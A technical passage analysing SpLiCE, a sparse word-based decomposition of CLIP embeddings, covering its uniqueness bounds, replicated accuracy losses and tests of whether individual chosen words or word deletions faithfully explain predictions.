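- 0.35 "cat" plus 0.75 "bathing cat".

If the photograph shows a dry cat next to a sink, the first list is correct. But counting the words doesn't distinguish the two lists, and the Lasso selects the second because its total weight is 1.10 instead of 1.40. OMP selects the second too. The solvers don't cause this error, because the embedding alone doesn't contain enough information to identify the right list.

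A classical result in sparse coding gives a condition under which this can't happen. Let μ (mu), the coherence of the dictionary, be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its words. If a sum of k words satisfies

k < ½(1 + 1/μ),

then no other sum of k or fewer words equals it. Under the same condition, OMP is guaranteed to find the right words, and so is minimizing ‖w‖₁ among exact solutions.

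The proof of uniqueness starts by supposing that two different sums of k words are equal. Subtracting one from the other then gives a combination of at most 2k words that adds up to zero. If the largest weight in this combination has size a, the other words must together contribute an amount of size a in the direction of that weight's word to cancel it. There are at most 2k − 1 other words, and each contributes at most aμ, so they cannot cancel it if (2k − 1)μ is less than 1, which is the condition above.

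If two words in the dictionary have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the bound is ½(1 + 1/0.9) ≈ 1.06, so the guarantee covers only one-word sums. SpLiCE's vocabulary allows similarities up to 0.9 before centering. Centering probably lowers a similarity of 0.9 to about 0.7, which raises the bound only to 1.21. For the guarantee to cover two-word sums, every pair of words would need a similarity below 1/3, and for ten-word sums, below 1/19.

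No choice of vocabulary could do much better. In 512 dimensions, any 15,000 vectors must include a pair with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.043, so the guarantee can cover at most 12 words. Bhalla and colleagues recommend using 10 to 30 words.

However, the bound describes the worst case, because it depends on the most similar pair of words in the dictionary, even if an image has nothing to do with either. A solver may well recover a sum of dissimilar words, such as "cat", "sink" and "birthday party", even when the bound doesn't guarantee it. But the bound also assumes that the words rebuild the embedding exactly. Real decompositions leave a residual, so many different lists may fit almost equally well.

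Centering creates a further ambiguity. A positive combination of the centered words sums to zero, so adding it to any decomposition leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The Lasso penalty rules out such additions because they increase the total weight.

For a given λ, the Lasso always has a single best reconstruction, and unless some embeddings are exactly dependent on each other, it also has a single best list of weights. But that list can change abruptly even when the image embedding barely changes. Suppose two words have a cosine similarity of 0.9, λ is 0.2, and an image has a similarity of 0.30 to both. Each word then gets a weight of 0.053. If the similarity to the second word falls to 0.29, its weight drops to zero and the first word's weight rises to 0.100, yet the two reconstructions still have a cosine similarity of 0.97.

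Summing the weights of near-synonyms before comparing images would remove much of this instability. In the example, the combined weight falls only from 0.105 to 0.100.

The same problem affects models that predict brain activity from word embeddings. *Disentangling Superpositions* reports that correlated directions in the embeddings let different combinations of meanings give identical predictions, so researchers can't tell from the fitted weights which meanings a part of the brain responds to.

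## How much accuracy survives when only a few words are allowed

The usual way to test whether a word list preserves what CLIP does with an image is to replace the image's embedding with its reconstruction from the list and repeat zero-shot classification. This test works even when several lists fit the image about equally well. Accuracy is the share of reconstructions that get the correct label. Faithfulness is the share that get the same label as the original embedding, correct or not. Many papers also report the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original embedding, which doesn't depend on a set of labels.

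Bhalla and colleagues found that SpLiCE had accuracy close to CLIP's but low cosine similarity. Other groups have since measured much larger losses of accuracy.

### How λ trades words for fit

Raising the penalty λ shortens the word list but worsens the fit. For example, suppose a centered image has cosine similarities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 with six mutually perpendicular words, and no similarity to any others. Perpendicular words don't compete, so each one's weight is its similarity minus λ, or zero if λ is larger:

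| λ | Words used | Cosine similarity with the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 0.60 |
| just above 0 | 6 | 0.62 |

The first few words bring most of the improvement. No value of λ gives more than 0.62, because the rest of the image embedding lies in directions that these words don't cover.

To plot the trade-off for a real dataset, researchers decompose all the test images at several values of λ. Each value gives one point, with the average number of words per image on the horizontal axis and accuracy or cosine similarity on the vertical axis.

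Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, drew such a curve for text. They decomposed the embeddings of class prompts such as "A photo of a cat" before and after training replaced the prompt's ordinary words with learned vectors. With λ at 0.01, the decompositions of the learned prompts reached a cosine similarity of 0.98 but used about 450 words each, which Kamiya and colleagues say is not a concise explanation. They also warn that the 0.98 similarity applies to the whole list, not to the ten largest terms they display. The same caution is needed for SpLiCE's published examples, which show the top seven words of lists with up to 20.

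### The original results

Bhalla and colleagues tested SpLiCE on CIFAR-100, MIT States and ImageNet, using the ViT-B/32 version of OpenCLIP. They compared their 15,000-entry vocabulary with two other kinds of dictionary of the same size. One consisted of random directions. They learned the other by fitting its vectors and the weights together to reconstruct COCO embeddings as closely as possible, with separate dictionaries for images and captions.

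The words preserved zero-shot accuracy much better than either alternative and came close to CLIP's own accuracy. Their results were weakest on ImageNet until its class names were added to the vocabulary. In cosine similarity, however, the words were often no better than the random directions.

Random directions are a stronger baseline for cosine similarity than they sound, because a sum of ten meaningless vectors can look like a moderately good reconstruction. Among 15,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the one nearest to a given centered image typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.17 with it. The directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so their contributions add up. By a rough calculation, a sum of the ten nearest would have a cosine similarity of between 0.4 and 0.5 with the image.

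On four more datasets, Bhalla and colleagues used between 20 and 35 words per image:

| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL10 (ten kinds of objects) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| VOC2007 (everyday objects) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The paper calls the overall drop in accuracy minor. That is fair for SUN397 and STL10, but on VOC2007 accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.83, which roughly doubled the error rate. CLIP's published score on VOC2007, which the paper also lists, is 0.83 as well, but the right comparison is the 0.92 from the paper's own run of the model. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for gender and from 0.91 to 0.88 for whether the person wears glasses.

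With 512 words per image, SpLiCE recovered all of CLIP's accuracy. It matched CLIP's score of 0.552 on ImageNet and scored slightly higher than CLIP on MIT States (0.474 compared with 0.469) and CIFAR-100 (0.768 compared with 0.750). This is a useful check that the procedure has no serious bug, but it is very weak evidence that words are a good way to describe the embeddings. If nonnegative sums of the dictionary vectors can produce every vector in a 512-dimensional space, then by Carathéodory's theorem each vector needs at most 512 of them. This holds whatever the dictionary vectors mean, so 15,000 random directions would pass the same test. A list of 512 words is also too long to be a practical description of a photograph.

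The CIFAR-100 result also shows that accuracy is different from faithfulness to CLIP. SpLiCE scores 1.8 percentage points higher than CLIP, so its predictions must differ from CLIP's on at least 1.8% of the images.

### Probes and retrieval

Bhalla and colleagues also trained linear classifiers, known as probes. On CIFAR-100, a probe trained on CLIP embeddings scored 0.97 on those embeddings and 0.96 on reconstructions from three words. Probes trained on the reconstructions scored 0.95 at every length from 3 to 117 words. On MIT States, every probe scored between 0.882 and 0.884, whether its input was a reconstruction from four or more words or the full embedding.

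These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define the score, and they are far above the same model's zero-shot accuracy on the two datasets (0.75 and 0.47). Whatever the score measures, it hardly changes between 3 words and 117, so it isn't sensitive enough to show what the shorter list leaves out.

A probe can also use the word weights directly instead of the reconstruction. On CelebA, such a probe scored 0.88 for glasses and 0.89 for gender, while zero-shot classification of the reconstructions scored 0.88 and 0.97. Peirone and colleagues trained similar classifiers on SpLiCE's weights to recognize the main activity in a video. The classifiers reached a mean average precision (a standard score for ranked predictions) of 86.1%, but they needed about 633 words. A short word list for each video therefore doesn't guarantee a short explanation of a classifier trained on those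 lists.

Retrieval is harder than classification because the model has to pick the one caption that belongs to an image, or the one image that belongs to a caption, from many candidates. Bhalla and colleagues tested it on sets of 1,024 COCO examples. When only a few words were allowed, words did better than both random and learned dictionaries. Above about 30 words, dictionaries learned from images were slightly better at finding an image for a caption.

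Peirone and colleagues give figures for SpLiCE's losses relative to CLIP:

| Task | CLIP, correct match first | SpLiCE, correct match first | CLIP, in top ten | SpLiCE, in top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO, image to caption | 51.9% | 32.3% | 90.2% | 76.4% |
| COCO, caption to image | 47.5% | 29.9% | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Flickr30k, image to caption | 67.2% | 36.4% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Flickr30k, caption to image | 63.6% | 36.8% | 92.3% | 74.2% |

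The correct match is still in the top ten about three times out of four, but the reconstructions often lose the details that distinguish it from similar candidates.

### Removing one design choice at a time

Bhalla and colleagues tested which parts of SpLiCE matter by changing one at a time. They allowed negative weights, left out the centering, or replaced the LAION vocabulary with a concept list that a language model had written for earlier concept bottleneck models. They measured accuracy and cosine similarity on CIFAR-100 and semantic relevance on COCO.

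Semantic relevance is the Hausdorff distance between the CLIP embeddings of the words in a decomposition and those of the words in the human captions. To compute it, one finds the distance from each word to its nearest neighbour in the other set and takes the largest of these distances. One stray word can therefore determine the score, even if the others match well.

Centering has the clearest support of the three choices, because leaving it out made all three measures worse, as expected from the geometry of uncentered words.

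The language model's list significantly reduced accuracy and cosine similarity. This may be due more to the list's length than to its source, since such lists are usually much shorter than 15,000 entries.

Allowing negative weights slightly improved the cosine similarity but made the words less relevant to the captions. Bhalla and colleagues explain that words with negative weights often name things that aren't in the image. That is plausible, but the measure exaggerates the problem because it includes every word with a nonzero weight. A negative weight on "dog" counts the same as a positive one, although a reader who understood the minus sign could tell them apart. The experiment therefore supports nonnegative weights as a way to make decompositions easier to read, but it doesn't show that they make decompositions more accurate, and they fit slightly less well.

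### Later measurements

Three groups have since run SpLiCE as a baseline, and all found much larger losses of accuracy. Peirone et al. and Gordon et al. used OpenAI-style vision transformers. Ozdemir, Christensen et al. (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, used CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and ran SpLiCE's official code with its default settings. They report accuracy separately for two sets of classes, but this split matters only for methods that need training, so the table gives the harmonic mean of the two.

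| Measured by | CLIP model | Images | CLIP | SpLiCE | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peirone and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 61.9% | 42.9% | 69% |
| Gordon and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 500 ImageNet classes | 63% | 37% | 59% |
| Gordon and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 500 ImageNet classes | 75% | 48% | 64% |
| Ozdemir and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 53.0% | 30.0% | 57% |
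| Ozdemir and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 100 ImageNet classes | 69.3% | 38.9% | 56% |
| Ozdemir and colleagues | ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 27.0% | 66% |
| Ozdemir and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Places365 (scenes) | 36.2% | 28.2% | 78% |
| Ozdemir and colleagues | ResNet-50 | CUB (200 bird species) | 47.4% | 7.0% | 15% |

Except on the birds, SpLiCE kept 56% to 78% of CLIP's accuracy in these tests, compared with 90% to 100% on the four additional datasets in the original paper.

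The losses look even worse when measured by faithfulness, the share of reconstructions that preserve CLIP's prediction. On ImageNet, Peirone and colleagues found a faithfulness of 51.3%, so nearly half of the predictions changed, while accuracy fell by 19 points. Many of these changes replaced one wrong label with another, which doesn't affect accuracy, since CLIP was already wrong on 38% of the images. Faithfulness is therefore more relevant for explaining CLIP's predictions, including its mistakes. It was about the same on photographs of food (51.8%) and much lower on flowers (26.1%).

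### Why the measurements differ

All three groups were promoting a competing method, so they had little reason to tune SpLiCE carefully. Differences in the set-ups could also explain part of the disagreement.

I think the number of words is the setting most likely to matter, and it is also the one the papers document least.

Peirone and colleagues don't give λ or the number of words for their image tests. Gordon and colleagues don't either, but they report that the ten strongest words account for 79% of the total squared weight with ViT-B/32 and 89% with ViT-L/14, so a few words dominate their decompositions. The original results on the four additional datasets used 20 to 35 words.

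Peirone and colleagues report the length in only one case, and it supports this explanation. They adapted SpLiCE to videos, using a newer CLIP-like model called Perception Encoder, and set λ to 0.1, which gave about 40 words per video. On a task of choosing the right clip out of five, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 79.0% when the clips came from different videos, and from 37.6% to 34.6% when they came from the same one. On action recognition, mean average precision fell from 31.3% to 26.9%. These losses are proportionally much smaller than those on ImageNet, although the tasks also differ.

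Default settings that suit one CLIP model may not suit another. Because λ is a threshold on similarity, a model whose centered images and words are less similar will get fewer words at the same λ. If no word reaches the threshold, the reconstruction is the average image, and every such image gets the same label. This could have happened to some images in the ResNet-50 tests, though Ozdemir and colleagues don't report word counts that would confirm it.

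The ResNet-50 model is probably not the cause. Bhalla and colleagues tested it with a vocabulary of 10,000 single words and got curves similar to their main results, though with lower accuracy overall. Model size doesn't explain much either, since Gordon and colleagues found that SpLiCE kept a similar share of each model's accuracy for ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14.

Gordon and colleagues added the class names to SpLiCE's 15,000-entry vocabulary, so missing names can't explain the accuracy losses they found. The losses are surprising, given how much the names helped in the original ImageNet test. One possible explanation is that the fit spreads its weight over a class name and its near-synonyms, which may point towards the wrong one of two similar classes.

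For birds and flowers, on the other hand, the vocabulary probably matters a lot. Few common words distinguish one species of sparrow from another, whereas "kitchen" or "beach" narrows down a scene considerably. But the vocabulary doesn't explain why SpLiCE kept 99% of CLIP's accuracy on SUN397 and only 78% on Places365, since both datasets consist of scenes. To separate the causes, someone would have to run SpLiCE on several models with the same vocabulary and the same number of words.

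### Comparing the reconstructions directly

Zhao, Li and colleagues argue in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) that SpLiCE loses a substantial part of the information in an embedding. They compared it on the ImageNet validation set with a method that learns its directions from the images. At comparable numbers of concepts, the learned method's reconstructions had much higher cosine similarity to the original embeddings than SpLiCE's did, with both ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14.

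The two methods' concept counts aren't directly comparable, though. With 50 concepts, the method of Zhao and colleagues describes every image with the same 50 directions and can use all of them at once, with positive or negative weights. A 50-word SpLiCE decomposition selects its words from 15,000, and the selection can differ for each image. The learned directions also come from a singular value decomposition, which finds the shared directions that minimize squared error on the data, so they should fit well.

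Zhao and colleagues also prove that any method with a fixed vocabulary must make some error if the vocabulary can't express the true concepts. Let δ be the distance between the true concept vectors and the closest combinations of vocabulary vectors. The total error is at least δ times a number that depends on how strongly the images vary along their weakest concept.

The theorem is correct but probably gives no useful bound on SpLiCE's error. It allows combinations with any number of words and weights of either sign. If SpLiCE's 15,000 word vectors span all 512 dimensions, as they almost certainly do, such combinations can express any concept vector exactly. Then δ is zero, and the theorem guarantees only that the error is at least zero. SpLiCE's error comes from its limits on the number and sign of the weights, which the theorem leaves out.

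Cosine similarities from different papers are also hard to compare. Gordon and colleagues report average cosine similarities for SpLiCE of 0.58 with ViT-L/14 and 0.69 with ViT-B/32, with relative squared errors of 0.35 and 0.22. These figures can't all describe the same vectors. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.58, the relative squared error is at least 1 − 0.58², or about 0.66, even after rescaling. Variation between images can lower this minimum for the averages, but not to 0.35.

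The figures would roughly fit together if the cosines were for centered embeddings and the errors were relative to the full ones. About 47% of the squared length of an OpenAI image embedding is common to all images, which leaves 53% for the words to explain, and 0.66 × 0.53 is 0.35. The same calculation for ViT-B/32 gives 0.28 instead of 0.22. Centering matters because the average image alone has a cosine similarity of about 0.69 with a typical full embedding. A cosine of 0.58 would be respectable for a short list of words if it were measured on centered embeddings, but on full embeddings it would be worse than using the average image with no words.

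### What the missing part contains

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that accuracy can be high while cosine similarity is low because CLIP embeddings contain both the meaning of an image and non-semantic "noise", such as traces of the lighting or the camera angle. On this account, words capture only the meaning, so the reconstruction is far from the original embedding but loses nothing important.

An alternative explanation is that class labels test only a small part of the embedding. CLIP ranks class i above class j when the image's dot product with tᵢ − tⱼ, the difference between the two text embeddings, is positive. With K classes, these differences span at most K − 1 dimensions, which is one for a choice between two labels, such as glasses or no glasses, and 99 out of 512 for CIFAR-100. A CIFAR-100 reconstruction could therefore be completely wrong in the other 413 dimensions without changing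 any label.

In the example of the cat and the sink, the image embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0), "cat" is (1, 0, 0) and "dog" is (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the reconstruction uses only the word "cat", its cosine similarity with the image is 0.8, and zero-shot classification still scores "cat" above "dog". Accuracy is perfect, but the reconstruction has lost the sink, which is real content in the image.

Some results fit both explanations. At a similar cosine similarity, words preserve accuracy far better than random directions do, which could be because words capture meaning and leave out noise. But the class names are also texts, so a dictionary of texts will tend to preserve the directions in which texts differ, and the test depends only on those directions. The small gain of 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 with 512 words could mean that the reconstruction filtered out some noise, but it could also have other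 causes.

Some classification tasks need only a small part of the information in an embedding. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt embeddings from 50 learned directions and used them to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Average accuracy was 85.5%, slightly higher than the 84.8% for the full embeddings. On camera-trap photographs with 182 classes of animals, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 6.2% to 3.8%. More classes don't always mean a larger loss, however. SpLiCE lost almost nothing on the 397 scene classes of SUN397 and 9 points on the 20 object classes of VOC2007, perhaps because VOC photographs often show several kinds of objects and a short list may skip some of them.

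We can best tell the explanations apart by testing for content that is clearly meaningful. If only noise were missing, SpLiCE should do about as well as CLIP on every such test. But a bird's species is part of what a picture shows, and accuracy on CUB fell from 47% to 7%. Bhalla and colleagues blame the ImageNet losses on missing words for species, which implies that the reconstructions lack some meaning. The drop in caption retrieval also suggests this, since captions describe objects and actions much more often than camera angles.

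Peirone and colleagues provide more detailed evidence from pairs of videos that people had rated for similarity in several respects. They calculated similarity scores from the original embeddings and from SpLiCE's reconstructions, in both cases by comparing each video with the other's caption, and correlated the scores with the human ratings:

| Aspect of the videos | Original embeddings | SpLiCE reconstructions |
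| --- | --- | --- |
| Main action | 0.511 | 0.506 |
| Order of actions | 0.476 | 0.470 |
| Main objects | 0.575 | 0.530 |
| Main subjects | 0.579 | 0.410 |
| Location | 0.444 | 0.319 |

The reconstructions preserved almost everything about actions but lost a good deal about who was in the video and where it took place. That information is meaningful, which contradicts the idea that only noise is missing. The vocabulary may be responsible, because it came from the captions of first-person videos, which mostly describe what the camera wearer is doing and to which objects. If so, a vocabulary with more words for people and places might recover much of the loss. Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP's image embeddings also contain information about which colour belongs to which object, and no list of separate words, however long, would recover that.

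Some of the missing content may still be noise, but cosine similarity can't measure how much because it weights every direction equally. For example, SpLiCE had a lower cosine similarity with ViT-L/14 than with ViT-B/32 but kept a slightly larger share of CLIP's accuracy. A more direct test would be to subtract the reconstruction from the original embedding and train a classifier on the difference alone. If the difference contains only noise, the classifier should recognize lighting and camera angles but do no better than chance on bird species or on objects missing from the word list.

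## Testing whether the chosen words can be trusted

If CLIP gives the reconstructed embedding the same label as the original, the word list works as a whole, but any single word may still be wrong. A word can also be right in one of three senses and wrong in another. It may describe the image, it may describe what CLIP's embedding of the image contains, or a prediction made from the embedding may depend on it.

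For ImageNet's "kimono" class, Bhalla and colleagues found that "doll" was the seventh most common word, although every picture in the class showed a real person. The word is wrong for the images but may still describe their embeddings accurately, if CLIP learned to associate kimonos with dolls. They interpret it as a bias of this kind.

A word can also be true of both the image and the embedding without affecting a prediction. In the three-entry example, the image's embedding is 0.8 "cat" plus 0.6 "sink". Each word's contribution to the choice of "cat" over "dog" is its weight times the difference between its similarities to the two labels. "Cat" contributes 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32. "Sink" is perpendicular to both labels, so it contributes nothing despite its large weight.

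Different tests therefore support different claims:

| Test | What a good result supports |
| --- | --- |
| People rate the words, or researchers compare them with captions or image labels | The words describe the image |
| The reconstruction is close to the original embedding, or gets the same labels | The list as a whole describes the embedding |
| Removing a word changes a prediction | The prediction depends on the word |

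*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) makes a similar distinction for explanations of vision models in general. Studies with people can show whether an explanation is understandable. To test whether it reflects the model's computation, researchers need a procedure that turns the explanation back into outputs, which they can compare with the model's own.

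### Do the words describe the image?

Bhalla and colleagues ran a user study with twenty ImageNet images, chosen at random from those the model had classified correctly. For each image, participants saw the six most important concepts from each of two methods. They rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for relevance to the image, relevance to the model's prediction, and informativeness. The study compared SpLiCE with IP-OMP and with Label-Free CBM, a concept bottleneck model that gets its concepts from a language model.

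SpLiCE got better ratings overall than both competitors. Its advantage was statistically significant, at a threshold of p = 0.01, for relevance to the image and informativeness, but the paper doesn't claim significance for relevance to the prediction.

These ratings are reasonable evidence that people find SpLiCE's word lists more fitting than those of two earlier methods. They are weaker evidence that the words are accurate, because they are comparative and cover only twenty images. The paper's text also doesn't give the number of participants.

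The ratings for relevance to the prediction are the hardest to interpret. Participants couldn't see how the model reached its answer, so they could only judge whether a word sounded like a good reason. If a model recognized boats mainly by the water around them, "ocean" would be the faithful explanation, but people might prefer "hull". Using only correctly classified images makes this worse, since a word that fits the picture will usually seem to fit the prediction too. Misclassified images would better separate words that fit the picture from words that fit the prediction.

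Captions allow a larger comparison without new ratings. Bhalla and colleagues compared versions of SpLiCE using a semantic relevance score, the Hausdorff distance between the chosen words and the caption's words. This score depends on mismatches in both directions. For the photograph of a cat in a bathroom, either the extra word "shampoo" or the missing word "toilet" could set the score, whichever is the worse mismatch.

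The score has two weaknesses as a test of truth. Captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so a correct entry such as "macro shot" can worsen the list's score just as a false one would. The distances also come from CLIP's own text embeddings, which place opposites close together. Before centering, the average similarity of 0.72 between antonyms corresponds to a distance of 0.75, compared with about 0.81 for unrelated words if they share two thirds of their squared length. The score would then penalize calling a ripe fruit "unripe" slightly less than using an unrelated word.

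In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) checked individual words against image labels. They had a multimodal language model judge which concepts were present in each of 3,982 photographs from THINGS, a dataset of everyday objects. For the 174 concepts whose names are in a 10,000-word SpLiCE vocabulary, they tested whether the word had a higher weight when the concept was present.

SpLiCE used 13.5 words per image on average, but the exact name of a concept had zero weight in 92.7% of the images that showed the concept. For 41 of the 174 concepts, the name never appeared for any image that showed the concept. The average AUROC was 0.536, while guessing would score 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a concept's name gets a higher weight in a random image with the concept than in a random image without it, counting ties as half.

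That near-chance AUROC comes almost entirely from missing words, not false ones. A word that appears in 7.3% of the images with its concept, and in none of the others, has an AUROC of 0.073 + 0.927/2, or about 0.537. Every false appearance lowers that number. If both published figures come from the same fit, an AUROC of 0.536 means the word appears in at most about 0.3% of the images without the concept. For a concept present in one image out of ten, at least about 70% of the word's appearances would then be correct.

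So a word's presence is much more informative than its absence. Many omissions are harmless. As Zhou and Gerych note, SpLiCE can describe a tiger with "tiger" and leave "animal" at zero. That description is still correct, but someone searching a collection for "animal" to find every animal would miss the image.

Two methods that used image labels did far better on this test, scoring 0.907 and 0.868. Both learned their concept directions from images of other object classes, labelled by the same language model, and both used a newer image encoder. SpLiCE had no labels to learn from, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the combined benefit of labels and a better encoder than for a fault in sparse decomposition.

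Gordon and colleagues give examples of false appearances from COCO. For "microwave", the four images with the highest weight under SpLiCE showed entire kitchens, while those under their own method, SCoCCA, clearly showed a microwave. For "traffic light", the competing methods often returned ordinary roads or stop signs. These few published examples don't establish an error rate, and a kitchen may well contain a microwave. But the examples suggest that in ordinary scenes, a word can get its weight from the things that usually surround the object. THINGS may hide this problem because its photographs focus on single objects.

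### Editing a word out

To test whether a prediction depends on a word, researchers set the word's weight to zero, rebuild the embedding from the remaining words, and classify it again. The other weights must stay fixed, because refitting them could shift the removed word's contribution to similar words.

The same edit works on a linear probe that takes the weights as its input. The probe's score is b + Σ vⱼwⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight of word j in the image, vⱼ is the probe's coefficient for that word, and b is a constant. A user can remove word j's term for one image by setting wⱼ to zero, or for all images by setting vⱼ to zero.

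Bhalla and colleagues tried both on CelebA's portraits by removing "glasses" and "eyewear":

| Classifier | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for glasses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE reconstruction | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Zero-shot, after the edit | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the word weights | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Probe, after the edit | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The paper describes this as surgical removal of the information about glasses. The zero-shot result is fairly selective, with a loss of 19 points for glasses and 1 for gender. The probe lost 29 points for glasses but also 4 for gender, so the description fits that result less well.

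The paper doesn't report how many of the test faces wear glasses, so it's unclear how much of the ability to detect them remains. If half do, guessing would score 0.50, and the edit would have removed half of the zero-shot classifier's advantage over guessing and about three quarters of the probe's. The probe may have lost more because its training penalized using many words, which made it rely on a few. Zero-shot classification compares the label with the entire reconstruction, so any remaining word that resembles "glasses" still helps.

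Also, a lower score shows only that a classifier built before the edit can no longer use the information as well. The information may still be there, because a new classifier trained on the edited word lists might recognize glasses from other words that tend to accompany them. Training one would be a better test of removal.

The second edit used Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs landbirds with land backgrounds, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. The probe was right for 98% of landbirds on land but 48% of waterbirds on land. Bhalla and colleagues removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". Accuracy rose to 60% for waterbirds on land and fell by only one percentage point for landbirds on land.

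This is better evidence than the CelebA result, because almost any damage to an embedding can lower accuracy, but damage is unlikely to correct the mistakes that a misleading background would cause. The edited probe still gets 40% of the waterbirds on land wrong. The published table covers only birds on land, so it doesn't show what happened to landbirds on water, where words for the sea or a lake could mislead the probe in the other direction.

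Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests unreliable for two reasons. Setting a concept to zero may not fully remove it, and may disturb other concepts. The edited embedding may also be unlike that of any real image, and a complex network can behave unpredictably on such inputs.

The first objection applies fully to SpLiCE, because many of its words overlap in meaning. The second, about unrealistic inputs, is less serious for zero-shot classification, because only a dot product follows the edit. Removing word k lowers a label's score by exactly wₖ(cₖ · t) before rescaling, where wₖ is the word's weight, cₖ is its vector, and t is the label's embedding. Unrealistic inputs would matter more if someone passed the edited embedding to an image generator.

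Because this arithmetic is so simple, a test can also succeed by construction. Ozdemir and colleagues test their method by splitting a label's score into one contribution per concept, subtracting the largest contributions, and measuring how far the score falls. The fall must equal the sum of the subtracted contributions, so it shows how concentrated the score is, but not whether CLIP itself relied on those concepts.

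Kumar and Ahuja propose checking any such measure by testing whether an explanation made of random concepts scores worse than a real one. For CelebA, this would mean removing random words with the same total weight as "glasses" and "eyewear". If accuracy for glasses hardly changed, that would show the original loss was due to the words' meaning. Bhalla and colleagues don't report this control.

### Why near-synonyms have to go together

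Removing one word can have very different effects on two nearly identical images. Suppose the two words in the earlier example, which had a cosine similarity of 0.9, are "glasses" and "eyewear". A tiny difference between images decided whether both words got a weight of 0.053 or one got 0.100 and the other got nothing.

Both reconstructions have the same dot product with "glasses", 0.100. The edits affect them differently:

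| Words removed | Dot product left, weight on both words | Dot product left, weight on "glasses" only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "glasses" | 0.047 | 0 |
| "eyewear" | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Someone who removed only "eyewear" would conclude that the concept matters for one image but not the other. Only removing both words gives the same answer for both images. This problem arises because sparse decompositions are not unique.

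Choosing the group takes judgement. One could remove every entry above some cosine similarity to the target word, but a strict cutoff leaves synonyms behind, and a loose one removes other concepts, possibly even antonyms. Bhalla and colleagues chose the Waterbirds words by hand, which can work better because it can catch words like "hiking" that indicate the same background as "forest" without being synonyms of it.

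### Editing the original embedding instead

All these edits start from SpLiCE's reconstruction or its weights, so they show what happens to a classifier that uses SpLiCE's output in place of CLIP's embedding. CLIP's own prediction may depend on information that the words leave out.

Editing the reconstruction gives Cw − wₖcₖ and discards the residual, r = z − Cw. Subtracting the word from the original embedding gives

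z − wₖcₖ = (Cw − wₖcₖ) + r,

which keeps r. This preserves details such as a bird's species, which short word lists often lose. It also makes the test more relevant to CLIP, because the edited vector differs from CLIP's embedding only by the word in question.

However, r can still contain some of the word that the user wants to remove, because every word with a nonzero weight has a dot product of λ with r. Suppose "glasses" is the only word used, its similarity to the image is 0.30 and λ is 0.2. Its weight is then 0.10, and subtracting 0.10 times its vector from the image embedding leaves a dot product of 0.20 with "glasses", two thirds of the original.

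In the bathing cat example with λ = 0.2, deleting every cat phrase makes the embedding more similar to "cat". Subtracting both "cat" and "bathing cat" leaves the residual (0.2, 0.1). After rescaling to length 1, this vector has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with "cat", compared with 0.80 before the edit.

Refitting the chosen words without the penalty before subtracting them avoids this. In the example, the subtraction then leaves nothing, not even the sink, because "bathing cat" had accounted for it. With real images, a refit leaves a remainder perpendicular to the chosen words, but subtracting only one of several overlapping words can still leave traces of it in the others.

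Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, delete whole groups of vectors instead of single words. They learn several vectors for each labelled concept and represent the concept's part of an image as a nonnegative sum of those vectors. Subtracting this sum from the embedding removes different versions of the concept together, including near-synonyms, and keeps the remainder that the method didn't explain. However, the main version needs labelled images, and the paper supports deletion with examples, not measurements.

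### When removing a word does too little

Gordon and colleagues tested editing on 500 ImageNet classes. They trained a classifier on CLIP embeddings, set the weight of an image's class concept to zero, and measured how much the probability of that class fell. To test insertion, they moved the weight from one class concept to another and measured how much the new class's probability rose.

| Test | CLIP model | SpLiCE | SCoCCA |
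| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall after removing a class concept | ViT-L/14 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Rise after inserting a class concept | ViT-L/14 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Fall after removing a class concept | ViT-B/32 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Rise after inserting a class concept | ViT-B/32 | 0.11 | 0.72 |

The classifier could evidently still recognize most images after SpLiCE's edit. Another method in the same comparison, which learns a direction from labelled examples of each concept, lowered the average probability by 0.93 with ViT-L/14, so the average must have been at least 0.93 before any edit. After SpLiCE's edit, it was still at least 0.73.

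Even the fall of 0.20 may overstate the word's effect. Gordon and colleagues compare the original embedding with the edited reconstruction, so the difference includes whatever the reconstruction lost before the edit. Comparing the reconstruction before and after the edit would isolate the word's effect.

Near-synonyms are the likely explanation. If "beagle" is removed from a list that also contains "hound" and "puppy", the remaining words still strongly suggest a beagle. Near-synonyms also make insertion harder, because moving the weight from "beagle" to "toaster" produces a mixture of "toaster" and the remaining dog words. A fairer test of SpLiCE would edit all the related words, as Bhalla and colleagues did for the forest backgrounds.

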